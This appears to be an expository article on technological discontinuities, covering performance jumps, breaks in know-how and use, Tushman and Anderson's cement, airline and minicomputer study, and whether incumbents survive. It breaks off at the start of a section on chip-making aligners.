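# Technological discontinuity: how abrupt change differs from incremental change, and why it strains institutions

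## What a technological discontinuity is and how it differs from incremental change

A technological discontinuity is an advance so large, or so different in kind, that refining the old technology cannot make it competitive again. The move from vacuum valves to transistors is a standard example. Incremental change improves a technology while keeping its working principles and building on skills people already have. Most technical progress is incremental. Discontinuities matter outside engineering because companies, armed forces, regulators and laws all rely on expectations about what a technology can do and who can use it, and those expectations may be unreliable after a discontinuity.

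### Incremental change

Small improvements can add up to a very large advance in a technology. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, quote the philosopher Bernard Mandeville, who wrote in 1714 about the warship, the most complex machine of his day. He credited its design to time and to many generations of builders who were no cleverer than one another, rather than to genius, as observers did.

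Progress of this kind is often regular enough to write down as a formula. In many industries the cost of a product falls with experience according to a power law:

p = αX^β

Here p is the cost of one unit, X is the number of units that makers have produced so far, and α and β are constants for the technology (β is negative when costs fall). If β is −0.32, every doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by about a fifth. T. P. Wright described this relation for aircraft manufacture in 1936, and later researchers found it in energy equipment, computers and light bulbs. People get better at their work even without new machines. At Horndahl, a Swedish steel mill, productivity rose by about 2% a year while the equipment stayed the same.

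The pace of incremental improvement varies. In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (2009), the economist Carlota Perez describes how a new technology arrives in a fairly primitive form and improves slowly while makers and users learn from one another. Improvement speeds up once the industry has settled on a dominant design (the version of a product that everyone accepts as the standard), then slows as the possibilities run out. Perez holds that major innovations are central to new investment, but that expansion depends on the many minor ones that follow. Field (1994) notes in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* that periods of incremental improvement can last for decades or even centuries before a breakthrough ends them, sometimes with little warning. Field adds that technology's fairly stable contribution to national growth hides these breaks, which are visible only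 in the history of particular sectors.

### From scientific paradigms to technological ones

The idea that a stretch of incremental change ends in a definite kind of break came to economics from the history of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that the scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, meaning an accepted achievement and the problems, methods and standards that go with it. Ordinary research fills in the paradigm. When enough results don't fit, the field may give it up for another, and the change is abrupt because the new paradigm brings its own problems and its own standard of a good answer. *Technological Paradigms and the Measurement of Innovation* gives a common summary of Kuhn, that progress happens only through such abrupt shifts.

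The economist Giovanni Dosi applied the analogy to technology and gave more attention to the periods of continuous change. When Dosi (1982) published *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, economists had two rival accounts of where technical progress comes from. Demand-pull theories treated it as a choice among existing technical options in response to the market, while technology-push theories left out economic activity. Dosi argued that technical and economic forces affect each other, and that institutions help set the direction of progress. This process produces a technological paradigm, which is a shared outlook among engineers on which problems are worth solving, which scientific principles apply and what counts as an improvement. Continuous change follows a path of improvement within a paradigm, which Dosi called a technological trajectory. A discontinuity occurs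 when a new paradigm arrives.

Designers of thermionic valves, the glass tubes in early radios and computers, worked on heat loss, vacuum quality, size and reliability. With transistors and other solid-state components, heat loss mattered less and miniaturization mattered far more. The new components did better on some of the old goals, but they also changed how engineers ranked those goals and where they expected the next gains to come from.

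Dosi and Nelson call any advance along a trajectory "normal", however big or fast, and reserve "radical innovation" for a change of paradigm. By this rule, a chip industry that doubles the number of transistors on a chip every two or three years for decades is making normal progress.

Dosi and Nelson base their case for paradigms on the finding that real products, when plotted, follow a few narrow paths. Aircraft, for example, followed one trajectory for civilian machines and another for military ones. Customers want different things, and prices differ between countries, so if engineers could combine and substitute techniques freely, products would scatter over a wide range of designs, and the scatter would grow with time. Dosi and Nelson take the narrowness as a sign that technical knowledge is cumulative and steers the search for improvements.

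There is no test for when a change of principle amounts to a new paradigm, and the answer depends on which product one examines. In *Technological Change within Nested Hierarchies*, a study of the computer industry and its suppliers, Funk counts the arrival of silicon transistors in the mid-1950s as a discontinuity for semiconductor makers. Mainframe computers built with those transistors performed better, but their designers did not have to rethink the machine, and most historians of computing see no discontinuity there. Other scholars, however, have counted the introduction of transistors into minicomputers as a discontinuity.

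### Three things that go by one name

Ehrnberg (1995), in *On the definition and measurement of technological discontinuities*, reviewed the research and found "great confusion" about what changes discontinuously. The term is used for at least three different things, which often occur together but can each occur alone. Many disputes over whether an event was a discontinuity are about which of the three the speaker means.

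A jump in performance is a measured result far above what the earlier trend predicted. Analysts state its size as the number of years the old trend would have needed to reach that result. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern*, built in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, put it about 400 years ahead of the trend in British warships. It was still an iron steamship, and it did not change how people travelled or traded. Its owners never filled the holds, ran it at a loss for years and sold it, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The size of the jump also depends on the curve used for the trend. The 400-year figure comes from extending a straight line or a steady percentage. Warship growth had been accelerating, and extending that accelerating curve reduces the jump to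 between 11 and 13 years.

Clear cases are rare. Grace examined 37 technological trends for evidence on how likely abrupt progress in artificial intelligence might be, and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. She warns that some of the data are unreliable and that the method involves many judgements.

A break in know-how makes established skills and knowledge obsolete, and it can happen without a jump in performance. One example comes from superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance below some threshold temperature. By the 1980s physicists had a successful theory of them, which they took to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. Earlier record holders had been metals and alloys, but in 1986 researchers found a superconductor in an unexpected class of material, a ceramic containing oxygen. Its threshold was around 30 kelvin,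 close to the existing trend, and nothing changed outside the laboratories. But the accepted guidance on which materials to try and how high the threshold could go no longer held for this class of material. The jump in performance came a year later, when a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin. In an industry, the same kind of break raises the question of whether the change is competence-enhancing, building on the skills of established firms, or competence-destroying, requiring skills they lack.

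A break in use is a rapid change in what people and organizations do with a technology, and it may come long after the invention. Funk gives the example of cars, which improved by small steps in the second half of the twentieth century, yet made it practical to build suburbs and commute long distances. Perez makes a similar point about home building, which did not have to be technically revolutionary for new housing at the edges of cities to keep enlarging the market for cars and electrical appliances. Where people lived and how they got to work changed within a few decades, although neither cars nor houses made a technical jump or adopted a new principle in those years.

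### Crossing the Atlantic

Steady progress on one measure can also produce a jump on another, as the record for crossing the Atlantic shows. Between 1838 and 1908, incremental improvements in steamships cut the crossing time by more than two-thirds. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Crossing the Atlantic*, the *Great Western* took 15 days and 12 hours in 1838, the *Europa* 8 days and 23 hours in 1848, the best ship of 1888 just over six days, and the *Lusitania* 4 days and 20 hours in 1908.

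Aircraft were improving too, and much faster. In 1905 the Wright brothers' machine flew 24 miles without landing. The longest flights reached 77 miles in 1908, 146 miles in 1909, 590 miles in 1913 and 1,056 miles in February 1914. By 1913 a French racing monoplane had flown at about 130 miles an hour, when the fastest liners averaged about 30. None of this touched the Atlantic record, because an aircraft that has to come down in the middle of the ocean has not crossed it. The shortest practical crossing was about 1,600 miles. If v is the speed of a craft and r its range, the record V in any year t is

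V(t) = max { v(t), over all craft with r(t) ≥ 1,600 miles }

As long as every aircraft fell short on r, gains in their v did not raise V, which was the speed of the fastest liner, about 26 knots from 1909. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots, and V rose about fourfold in a day. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts the jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the old trend was linear, the extra 80 knots over 351 years mean that ships had been gaining about 0.23 knots a year.

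Planes got faster for sixteen years before one had the range to cross the ocean, so those gains all reached the record at once. Grace points out that the first Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the record liner would average in 1909. With enough range to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Someone who watched the trends in both speed and range could have seen the jump coming. Grace says so explicitly of intercontinental missiles, which in 1957 cut the shortest time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Grace argues that one could have forecast this jump from the trend in rocket speeds, because a missile has to fly extremely fast to travel that far at all.

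Numbers like 351 years should be read with some caution. AI Impacts did not verify the records it collected, and by the same method Columbus's second voyage of 1493 scores 1,465 years, largely because his first had been slow and he now knew the route. The figure also depends as much on the trend before the event as on the event itself. Concorde reached 1,035 knots in 1973 but scores only 19 years, because aircraft had already made the trend steep.

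The 1919 flight was plainly a discontinuity in the record for crossing the Atlantic. In know-how, it was a discontinuity for liner designers, since nothing they knew about hulls and boilers would have helped them build Alcock and Brown's aircraft. For aircraft makers, it was a further step in work they already understood. Use changed very little at first. Passengers kept crossing by sea, and shipping lines kept competing for the Blue Riband, the unofficial title for the fastest liner, until the *United States* set the last record in 1952.

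Funk describes the same pattern in computing. Manufacturers improved vacuum tubes for radios and televisions until the tubes were good enough to change the trade-offs for designers of office equipment, and mainframe computers appeared in the early 1950s. Funk argues more generally that incremental improvements in components shift the trade-offs for whoever builds the larger product, until a different design or a different customer makes more sense than the old one.

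### Old technology in a new place

Alcock and Brown's aircraft was a wartime bomber converted for a new use, and Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, argues that many apparent breaks are of this kind. He borrows the idea of punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology, where species stay much the same for long periods and change in short bursts, often when a group branches off into a new habitat. In technology, he says, the critical event is likewise "speciation", the application of an existing technology to a new domain. The technology need not change much at that moment.

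Rapid change follows the technology's move into a new domain. Users there judge it by different criteria and may have more money to spend on it, so a new form of the technology can develop. *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* argues that this new form may then spread into further domains. To people in those domains it seems to come from nowhere, but anyone who had followed it from the start would have seen a modest move into a new domain and then a period of fast but understandable development.

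If Levinthal is right, we can't infer an abrupt invention from an abrupt effect, but much of the concept of discontinuity still holds. The Atlantic record did rise fourfold, whatever the history of the bomber. Breaks in use matter more on his account, because the move into a new use starts the other changes. Breaks in know-how still occur, but only for particular groups, since the skills that lose their value belong to people in the field the technology enters. Anyone hoping for a warning might watch neighbouring fields, where the technology may already be in ordinary use. His account does not cover every case, however. Nuclear weapons drew on fission, which physicists had only recently discovered and no earlier trade had used for another purpose.

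### What institutions take for granted

An institution is a lasting organization or set of rules, such as a firm, an armed service, a regulator or a body of law. Much of what an organization does is routine. As Dosi and Nelson describe it, each person knows a set of actions and which signal calls for each one. A worker on a production line receives a half-finished car, tightens certain screws and passes it on; a clerk receives the month's expense claims, compares them with the usual figures and sends a letter of protest. Nelson calls the norms and practices that divide and coordinate this work "social technologies". These routines and practices depend on certain facts about the physical technology staying the same.

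One such fact is which skills matter. Institutions hire, train and license people on that basis, and much of what those people know is tacit, meaning they can use it but could not fully write it down. If an organization turns out to need different tacit knowledge, it cannot buy it quickly.

Institutions also assume that they know what to measure. A paradigm supplies a standard of "better" that can seem self-evident while it lasts. Perez recalls that in the 1950s and 1960s people expected cars and aircraft to keep getting bigger, whereas they now expect microprocessors to shrink. The Blue Riband, the title for the fastest Atlantic crossing, is a small example of a standard that stayed in use after the technology had changed. Only passenger liners in regular service could hold it, so Alcock and Brown's 1919 flight did not count, and for the next three decades the title went to ships slower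 than their bomber.

The pace of change also determines how long a budget, a training course or a new rule can take. Air conditioning, introduced in American cars in 1954, took 24 years to reach 90% of those produced. Radial tyres, introduced in 1970, took less than eight. A regulator who took five years to write a standard, starting when each technology was introduced, would have finished 19 years before air conditioning reached that level but less than three years before radial tyres did.

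Finally, institutions make assumptions about who the actors are. Laws bind particular classes of people, and firms and armed services watch particular rivals. The first mainframe computers were highly novel, but their buyers already used punched-card machines. Funk gives this as one reason IBM, which dominated punched cards, could go on to dominate mainframes.

Incremental change leaves these assumptions alone because it keeps the working principles. New skills build on old ones, so an employer can keep its staff and add a training course. Performance improves but is still measured in the same way. Extending the trajectory gives a usable forecast, although Dosi and Nelson insist that uncertainty remains about costs and about who will succeed. Newcomers have to learn what the established organizations already know, which slows their entry. In most years, then, an institution can keep up by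 changing a number in a rule without changing its categories.

Which assumption fails depends on the kind of break. A jump in performance upsets measures and expectations of size and pace. When the *Great Eastern* struck a rock and tore a nine-foot gash in its hull, the ship was too big for repairers' standard methods, though they understood how iron ships worked. A break in know-how undermines the assumption about skills, and therefore the assumption about who is competent. A break in use may surprise the people who write the rules but not the engineers, because a familiar device suddenly has different users, or far more of them.

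Long success with one technology makes the assumptions behind it harder to see. Perez argues that a set of practices that works well becomes common sense in firms, government and households, where it encourages inventions that fit it and discourages others. Each era's institutions then become an obstacle to the next. In her account, the ministries of the 1960s resembled large mass-production companies, with manuals and clear hierarchies. Competition later forced the companies to reorganize around information technology. Public bodies faced no such pressure, and Perez estimates that they have typically lagged by twenty to thirty years. This is a broad historical judgement about how slowly public bodies copy firms' organizational methods. A government may take more or less time to respond to a particular new danger.

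## Cement, airlines and minicomputers: the study that gave the concept its tests

The idea that a break in know-how endangers established organizations is easy to illustrate with a few famous failures but harder to test. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson, who studied how organizations change, made one of the first attempts to test it across whole industries. In *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), they followed the American cement, airline and minicomputer industries from their beginnings to 1980 to see how abrupt technical change affected firms. The paper also introduced the distinction between competence-enhancing and competence-destroying change. Most later research about incumbents (organizations established under the old technology) and entrants (newcomers) has relied on that distinction.

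### The 1986 study

The study covered about a century of Portland cement (the ordinary cement in concrete), half a century of scheduled passenger airlines and a quarter of a century of minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than the mainframes of their time.

Tushman and Anderson chose one measure of performance for each industry and tracked the best equipment in use. For cement they used the daily output of the largest kiln, and for minicomputers the speed of the central processor. For airlines they used the number of seat-miles the most capable aircraft could provide in a year, where a seat-mile is one seat flown one mile. An aircraft with 150 seats that flies at 500 miles an hour for 3,000 hours a year provides 225 million seat-miles. The figure increases with both seats and speed, so it reflects both the first jets, which were much faster than propeller aircraft, and the first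 wide-body jets, which had far more seats.

Tushman and Anderson then worked out how much the best equipment improved from year to year. Most gains were small, but a few innovations brought gains so much larger that the researchers could identify those innovations as discontinuities.

They sorted these discontinuities into competence-enhancing and competence-destroying ones. A competence-destroying discontinuity requires new skills both to develop the product and to make it, according to the definition quoted by Rothaermel and Hill (2005) in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*. Either kind may concern the product itself or the process for making it.

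Tushman and Anderson measured uncertainty by how far analysts' published forecasts of demand missed the actual figure. If analysts forecast sales of 100 and customers bought 80, the error was 20/80, or 25%. They used growth in demand to measure what organization theorists call munificence, meaning how much room an industry offers its firms. They compared the years before a discontinuity with the years after it. The seven hypotheses, in plain terms, were these:

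1. Long periods of incremental change alternate with discontinuities, and each discontinuity either enhances or destroys competence.
2. Entrants start the competence-destroying discontinuities, and existing firms start the competence-enhancing ones.
3. Uncertainty is higher after a discontinuity than before it.
4. Demand grows faster after a discontinuity than before it.
5. After a competence-enhancing discontinuity, fewer firms enter for each one that leaves, and sales vary less between firms. After a competence-destroying discontinuity the opposite happens.
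6. When several competence-enhancing discontinuities follow one another, each adds less uncertainty and less growth than the last.
7. Firms that start a major change grow faster than the other firms in the industry.

The fifth hypothesis follows from the definitions. If a change lets firms keep using their existing staff, knowledge and routines, the leaders have a head start and newcomers have little to offer. If it makes these useless, newcomers start level with the leaders, or ahead of them if they already know the new technique.

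In all three industries, technology advanced in small steps and a few large ones, and both uncertainty and demand rose after the large ones. Entrants started the competence-destroying changes, and existing firms started the competence-enhancing ones. Turbulence among firms grew after competence-destroying changes and fell after competence-enhancing ones. The effects weakened over successive discontinuities. Firms that moved first grew faster.

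According to AcaWiki's summary of *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, all the basic hypotheses held, but the airlines had no competence-destroying change. The contrast between the two kinds of discontinuity therefore depends on cement and minicomputers alone. Even a century of cement-making contains only a handful of discontinuities, so reclassifying one could change the comparison.

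Classification also depends on whose skills one looks at. Tushman and Anderson studied airlines, which could buy jets and keep their routes, booking offices and most of their working methods. Companies that had built piston engines needed new knowledge to make jet engines, so a study of engine makers might have put the jet in the other class. The seventh finding has a different weakness. A firm that is already growing may be better able to afford the new equipment, so growth could be a cause of moving early as well as a result of it.

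Later research gave some support to the link between uncertainty and survival. In *Organizational Environments and Industry Exit*, Anderson and Tushman (2001) returned to the American cement and minicomputer industries to study when firms left. They compared uncertainty, munificence and industry complexity, and found that uncertainty mattered most.

### The rotary kiln

Cement makers heat limestone and clay to form hard lumps called clinker, then grind the clinker to powder. In the nineteenth century they used static kilns, which workers typically loaded, fired and emptied one batch at a time. A rotary kiln is a long, nearly horizontal cylinder that turns while one large flame burns at its lower end. Raw material enters at the upper end, moves slowly towards the flame and leaves as clinker, so the kiln can run without stopping.

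*Early rotary kilns*, a history of the machine in Britain and Ireland, dates the first workable patent to 1885, the first successful kiln in the United States to 1892 and the first in Britain to 1900. The kiln's immediate forerunner was a rotating cylinder used in the alkali industry, which handled one batch at a time. Levinthal's account of technologies that move into a new domain fits this history fairly well.

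Tushman and Anderson's measure was output per kiln. *Innovation Trends*, another history of British cement-making, has figures for an efficient works of 1900 with 45 static kilns, which made up to 1,100 tonnes a week. Early rotary kilns, up to 2 metres across and 25 metres long, made between 30 and 50 tonnes a day. The size of the jump is then roughly

static kiln: 1,100 / (45 × 7) ≈ 3.5 tonnes a day

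ratio: 30 / 3.5 to 50 / 3.5 ≈ 9 to 14

This estimate comes from one cement works. Tushman and Anderson's measure uses the largest static kiln anywhere as its baseline, which would give a smaller ratio. The jump is still very large for a single change of equipment.

A maker with static kilns could match the output by building more of them, but its labour costs would be higher. About 100 of the 300 workers at the 1900 plant operated the kilns, or one kiln worker for every 11 tonnes of weekly output. Wages were considerably higher in the United States than in Britain, and *Innovation Trends* gives this as a major reason American firms developed the rotary kiln.

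The change to rotary kilns was competence-destroying because skill in loading, burning and emptying a static kiln did little to help a firm control a continuous flow of material past a flame. Later rotary kilns, including Thomas Edison's much longer ones, worked on the same principle, so a firm that could run a short kiln had most of what it needed to run a long one. A firm's position in 1910 therefore depended a good deal on whether it had learned the new method in the previous fifteen years.

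### Competing designs and the dominant design

The 1986 study compared the years before and after a discontinuity. In 1990 Anderson and Tushman described what happens between one discontinuity and the next as a four-stage cycle. A discontinuity starts an "era of ferment", in which firms offer rival versions of the new technology while the new technology as a whole competes with the old. The competition ends when one version becomes the dominant design. Firms then refine that design incrementally until another discontinuity starts the cycle again.

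British cement makers faced a question typical of the second stage. They mixed their raw materials as a wet slurry, and nobody in Britain could be sure that slurry would work in the rotary kilns, which American makers used to burn dry materials. According to remarks in *Early opinions on rotary kilns*, the Associated Cement Manufacturers, a combine that had taken over many British works, sent a commission to inspect plants already running. The commission came back satisfied, and the company began building at once.

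Anderson and Tushman tested the cycle on cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. Where patents were not a significant factor, a single standard generally followed a discontinuity. Sales always peaked after the dominant design emerged. The discontinuity never became the dominant design, and the dominant design was never the best performer available when the industry adopted it. The machine that sets a performance record is usually an early version, and buyers may prefer one that is cheaper or easier to maintain.

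Anderson and Tushman expected the period of competing designs to last longer after a competence-destroying discontinuity, and to get shorter with each consecutive competence-enhancing one. They expected entrants to set the standard after the first kind and established firms to set it after the second. Their results confirmed the general point that a discontinuity's effect on existing competence influences both how long the period lasts and which type of firm introduces the standard.

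Anderson and Tushman's most surprising result was that, across the three industries combined, most of the observed technical progress came during eras of ferment. This appears to contradict Perez, who holds that improvement speeds up once a dominant design is in place, but the two claims may be about different things. Anderson and Tushman tracked the best machine on one measure, and rival designers have good reason to improve on that measure before a standard is set. Once the standard is set, engineers can work on cost, reliability and ease of manufacture, which the measure leaves out, and sales grow.

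In other cases, incremental change plainly produced most of the improvement. In *Radical Innovation*, Utterback (1993) cites two observers of industry, Ralph Gomory and Roland Schmitt, on memory chips, which went from one bit to one million bits in twenty years of step-by-step improvement after the invention of the transistor. Cement kilns are harder to judge. Some now make more than 10,000 tonnes a day, at least 200 times as much as the early rotary kilns, a far larger gain than the ninefold to fourteenfold one from the switch to rotary kilns. But some of the later gain came through further large steps, and the share that belongs to periods of competing designs depends on where the historian draws the lines between periods.

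This research is known to be weak at drawing those lines. Murmann and Frenken (2006) reviewed the empirical studies of dominant designs and concluded that researchers had to sort out conceptual and empirical problems before they could establish what a dominant design causes. Tushman himself, writing with Murmann in *Dominant Designs, Technology Cycles, and Organizational Outcomes*, conceded that there was confusion over the basic concepts.

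### The same pattern in 1.74 million components

Anderson and Tushman studied three industries and a few dozen machines. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) uses 1,739,040 product records from the catalogues of DigiKey and Mouser, two large distributors of electronic components. It examines "capabilities", single numerical properties of a type of component, such as the clock speed of a memory chip.

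For each capability, the yearly value is the one that only the best 1% of that year's new products reached. The frontier is the best yearly value to date, so it never falls. An advance is a rise in the frontier of more than 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 26%. An episode is an unbroken run of years with an advance.

In 29 hand-selected capabilities, 49 of 63 episodes (77.8%) lasted a single year. The share stayed between 72.4% and 82.8% at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79.3% of the window's total gain, compared with the third that perfectly steady growth would have given.

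These numbers support the older claim that large gains in performance come in short bursts with quieter periods between them. They don't show that something holds the bursts together or sets their timing. If advances fell at random, with the same probability p every year, an episode would end after one year with probability 1 − p. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's wider panel of 204 capabilities, 270 of 2,449 yearly observations were advances, so p is about 0.11 and chance alone would make about 89% of episodes last one year. The 29 hand-picked capabilities may well have advanced more often, which would lower that figure, but 77.8% is still not a surprisingly high share. The 79.3% is not surprising either, because every window starts in a year that M'Hamdi and Jeong chose for its large gain, and the years after it will usually look modest by comparison.

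The threshold also affects the count of episodes. A component that improved by a steady 20% a year would double in less than four years without ever producing an advance that met the main threshold, so it would not be counted. The study's charts do include some gradual improvers, such as memory clock speed.

Most products were far from the frontier. In the typical capability, only 1.46% of records came within 75% of the best level. The frontier and the ordinary product also sometimes moved in different directions. For example, in nine years when the frontier for programmable logic chips did not advance, the typical chip in the lower three-quarters of the range had on average about 36% fewer logic cells than the year before.

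M'Hamdi and Jeong then asked whether ordinary products help predict the next advance. They fitted two statistical models to the panel of 204 capabilities. The simpler one used four facts about the frontier's history, including its recent change and the time since the last advance. The other added twenty indicators of the surrounding market, such as the number of products, the shares of different manufacturers and the movement of the typical specification. They trained each model only on earlier years and then used it to predict the following year.

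The models were scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen advance above a randomly chosen non-advance. A coin toss scores 0.5. The added indicators lowered the score by 0.042 on average, and lowered it in 15 of 19 test years. They also made the model overconfident. Of the 40 predictions that put the chance of an advance between 30% and 40%, only 10% were followed by one.

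The evidence that markets hold no clues is weaker than it may seem. The earliest models were trained on as few as 55 observations, and a model with 24 variables can easily fit noise in so little data. In the worst year, 2009, there were only four advances to predict. But the average loss remained when M'Hamdi and Jeong left out the two worst years, and a different kind of model did no better, so the result does count against these twenty indicators in particular.

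A catalogue lists specifications but leaves out most of what Tushman and Anderson wanted to know. It omits prices, quantities sold and what customers bought the parts for, so it can reveal a jump in performance but not a break in use or know-how. M'Hamdi and Jeong could not tell whether an advance made any engineer's skills obsolete or whether the makers of the old parts lost money. Most of the advances are probably what Dosi and Nelson would call normal progress, since a component can gain 26% in a year without any change of principle.

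### Whether incumbents lose

Tushman and Anderson's second hypothesis concerns which firms start a competence-destroying change, though it is often remembered as a claim about which firms survive one. The evidence for the survival claim is more mixed, and the British cement makers are a counterexample to it. The bigger manufacturers had not invented the rotary kiln, but they had the money to buy it, and *Innovation Trends* records that they saw it as a means to a decisive cost advantage. The first rotary plant of the Associated Cement Manufacturers was to make some 3,000 tons a week, about as much as 120 of the static kilns described above.

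Utterback reviewed many cases and found that threatened firms usually take part in the new technology, often from a leading position, while still putting most of their money into the old one. Ignorance of the new technology therefore doesn't explain most failures. He draws on Arnold Cooper and Dan Schendel, who had studied established firms under threat. Sales of the old product often kept rising for a few years after the new one appeared, and the new product overtook it only after five to fourteen years. Firms kept investing in the old product even after its sales had begun to fall fast. Cooper and Schendel attributed this to the decision's effect on the skills and influence of the people who had to make it.

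One of Utterback's examples is IBM, which entered the minicomputer market eleven years after Digital Equipment and the personal computer market four years after Apple. It was three years behind Sun Microsystems in workstations with RISC, a simplified type of processor, although its own laboratories had pioneered RISC. Utterback also contrasts Sun with Digital, which had been a new entrant in the 1960s but was by then an incumbent. Sun introduced a RISC family in 1989 and had moved all its development to it by 1991, while Digital tried to support its successful older line as well and invested in RISC late and half-heartedly.

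Rothaermel and Hill offer a reason why some incumbents gain from a change that destroys their technical skills. To make money from an invention, a firm also needs complementary assets, such as factories, distribution, after-sales service and a reputation with customers. Rothaermel and Hill distinguish generic assets, which anyone can buy or hire on the open market, from specialized ones, which firms build up over years and which matter a great deal for selling a particular product.

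If generic assets are enough, entrants don't need the incumbents. Makers of electromechanical calculators had service networks because their machines often needed repair. Electronic calculators were more reliable, and entrants could sell them through ordinary office-equipment shops, so the old makers' service networks and engineering both lost their value. If the new product needs specialized assets, the incumbent still has something the entrant lacks. The British company EMI invented the CAT scanner but lost the market to GE Medical Systems, which had a strong reputation for quality and service in hospital equipment. Specialized assets also helped established pharmaceutical companies take a share of the profits from drugs they had not invented, through alliances with biotechnology firms.

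Rothaermel and Hill predicted that incumbents' average performance would fall after a competence-destroying discontinuity where generic assets were enough and rise where specialized ones were necessary. They found broad support for this in 26 years of data on four industries, each of which had gone through such a discontinuity. They also expected an incumbent's cash to matter more to its performance where entrants can manage alone, because it may have to buy one of them. Where entrants need a partner, they expected its research ability to matter more, because it has to judge which entrants have something worth selling. However, four industries are a small sample for comparing industries, and average performance can rise even when several well-known firms fail.

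Bergek, Berggren, Magnusson and colleagues went further in *Technological Discontinuities and the Challenge for Incumbent Firms* (2013), arguing from histories of gas turbines and cars that researchers had overestimated entrants, and that incumbents could often see the potential of a new technology and combine it with what they already knew. They called this "creative accumulation". This is hard for a firm, which has to improve the old technology, acquire the new one and integrate the two at the same time. In their cases the hard competition after a discontinuity was between incumbents, and it forced some of them out, sometimes years later.

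The car industry has since become a weaker example. Tesla, an entrant, was the largest maker of battery-electric cars by the early 2020s. Combining old and new knowledge worked well for hybrids, which still have an engine and a gearbox, but less well for battery-electric cars, which have neither. Incumbents also do badly in some changes that leave every component familiar, if they lose their architectural knowledge, which is knowledge of how the parts work together. Skills and complementary assets therefore explain much, but not all, of why some firms lose.

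### Whether anyone can identify a discontinuity at the time

A common objection to this research is that scholars recognize discontinuities only afterwards. Tushman and Anderson looked back over complete histories and selected the gains that stood out. If researchers are more likely to remember innovations that ruined companies, their data will show a link between discontinuities and ruin even if none exists. Hindsight can also distort how researchers classify a change's effect on skills. If they call a change competence-destroying because incumbents failed, they can't use those failures as evidence that competence-destroying changes harm incumbents.

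Fixing the rules in advance partly guards against hindsight. A researcher can choose the performance measure before looking at the firms, as Tushman and Anderson did, and judge skills from the work itself. Someone in 1900 could have worked out whether a kiln operator's knowledge would carry over to a rotary kiln. M'Hamdi and Jeong set a numerical threshold and vary it. Their rule still leaves some room for hindsight, since they picked the 29 capabilities by hand and admitted others to the wider panel only if they had changed by a minimum amount over the period.

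The rotary kiln suggests that people in an industry can sometimes recognize a discontinuity early, though not at the very beginning. It was patented in 1885, but no one ran it successfully for another seven years. An observer in 1890 would have had little reason to expect it to replace the static kiln. By about 1900 British manufacturers could visit working plants and see the difference, and they acted on what they saw.

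Predicting which firms will win is harder than recognizing the new technology. In 1993 Utterback described a discontinuity "in the making" in supercomputers. Cray and NEC built machines with a few very fast, expensive processors, and they faced a threat from new machines that linked hundreds or thousands of ordinary microprocessors. He noted that the leading firms in the new market were all entrants, as earlier cases suggested they would be, and he named Thinking Machines first. He doubted that IBM's attempt to pursue both technologies would succeed for long. He was right about the technology, and supercomputers have used large numbers of linked processors ever since. But Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and for much of the 2000s the world's fastest supercomputer was an IBM.

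## Chip-making aligners: how small redesigns displaced the market leader four times

Photolithographic aligners print circuit patterns on silicon. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the leading makers repeatedly lost their position to newcomers, although each new machine differed only modestly from the last. The distinction between competence-enhancing and competence-destroying change explains this poorly, because engineers at the established firms kept most of their skills. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, argued that those firms lost architectural knowledge, their grasp of how the parts work together.

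### What an aligner does

Manufacturers build a chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist, and shine light at it through a mask, a template that carries the pattern. The light changes the resist it reaches, and the manufacturer strips those areas away. The remaining resist marks where to deposit new material or etch the surface. A chip may need up to twenty rounds of this, and every layer must line up with the one beneath it. The aligner positions the mask over the wafer, holds the two in place and exposes the resist.

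Chip makers care about the smallest feature an aligner can print, the share of wafers that come out usable (yield), and the number of wafers it can handle in a given time (throughput). The first aligners printed features of about 15 to 20 microns, or thousandths of a millimetre. By 1990 some makers specified features smaller than half a micron.

The earliest commercial machines were contact aligners, which held the mask against the wafer and printed its shadow. They were simple and quick, but the contact could damage the mask and contaminate the wafer. The proximity aligner of 1973 held the mask slightly above the surface, at a distance that Chip History's *Canon* puts at about 5 microns. This improved the yield, but light spread a little as it crossed the gap, so the machine could not print such fine detail.

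Perkin-Elmer, a maker of optical instruments, introduced the scanning projection aligner in 1973 or 1974. It kept the mask well away from the wafer and used mirrors to project the mask's image onto it. *The Development of Device Lithography* describes spherical mirrors that gave a distortion-free image only within a narrow ring, so the machine had to scan. According to *The Near Impossibility of Making a Microchip*, 20% of Intel's chips in the late 1970s were saleable with contact printing and 60% with Perkin-Elmer's machine.

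The American firm GCA released the first stepper in 1978, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Appearance of projection aligners for lithography* (2019). A stepper projects a reduced image of the mask onto one small part of the wafer, moves the wafer and repeats the exposure. Nikon then introduced a second generation of steppers with larger lenses and a separate alignment at each site on the wafer.

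### Who led each generation

Henderson and Clark spent two years studying the industry. They collected research costs and sales for every product development project from 1962, when work on the first commercial aligner began, to 1986. They also interviewed more than a hundred people, including, where possible, the senior design engineer on each project. They wrote a short history of product development at each firm, then asked the people they had interviewed, and others who knew the firm well, to correct it.

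Henderson and Clark calculated the shares below as percentages of each machine type's cumulative sales up to 1986, adjusted for inflation.

| Type of aligner | Leading firm | Other leading firms |
|---|---|---|
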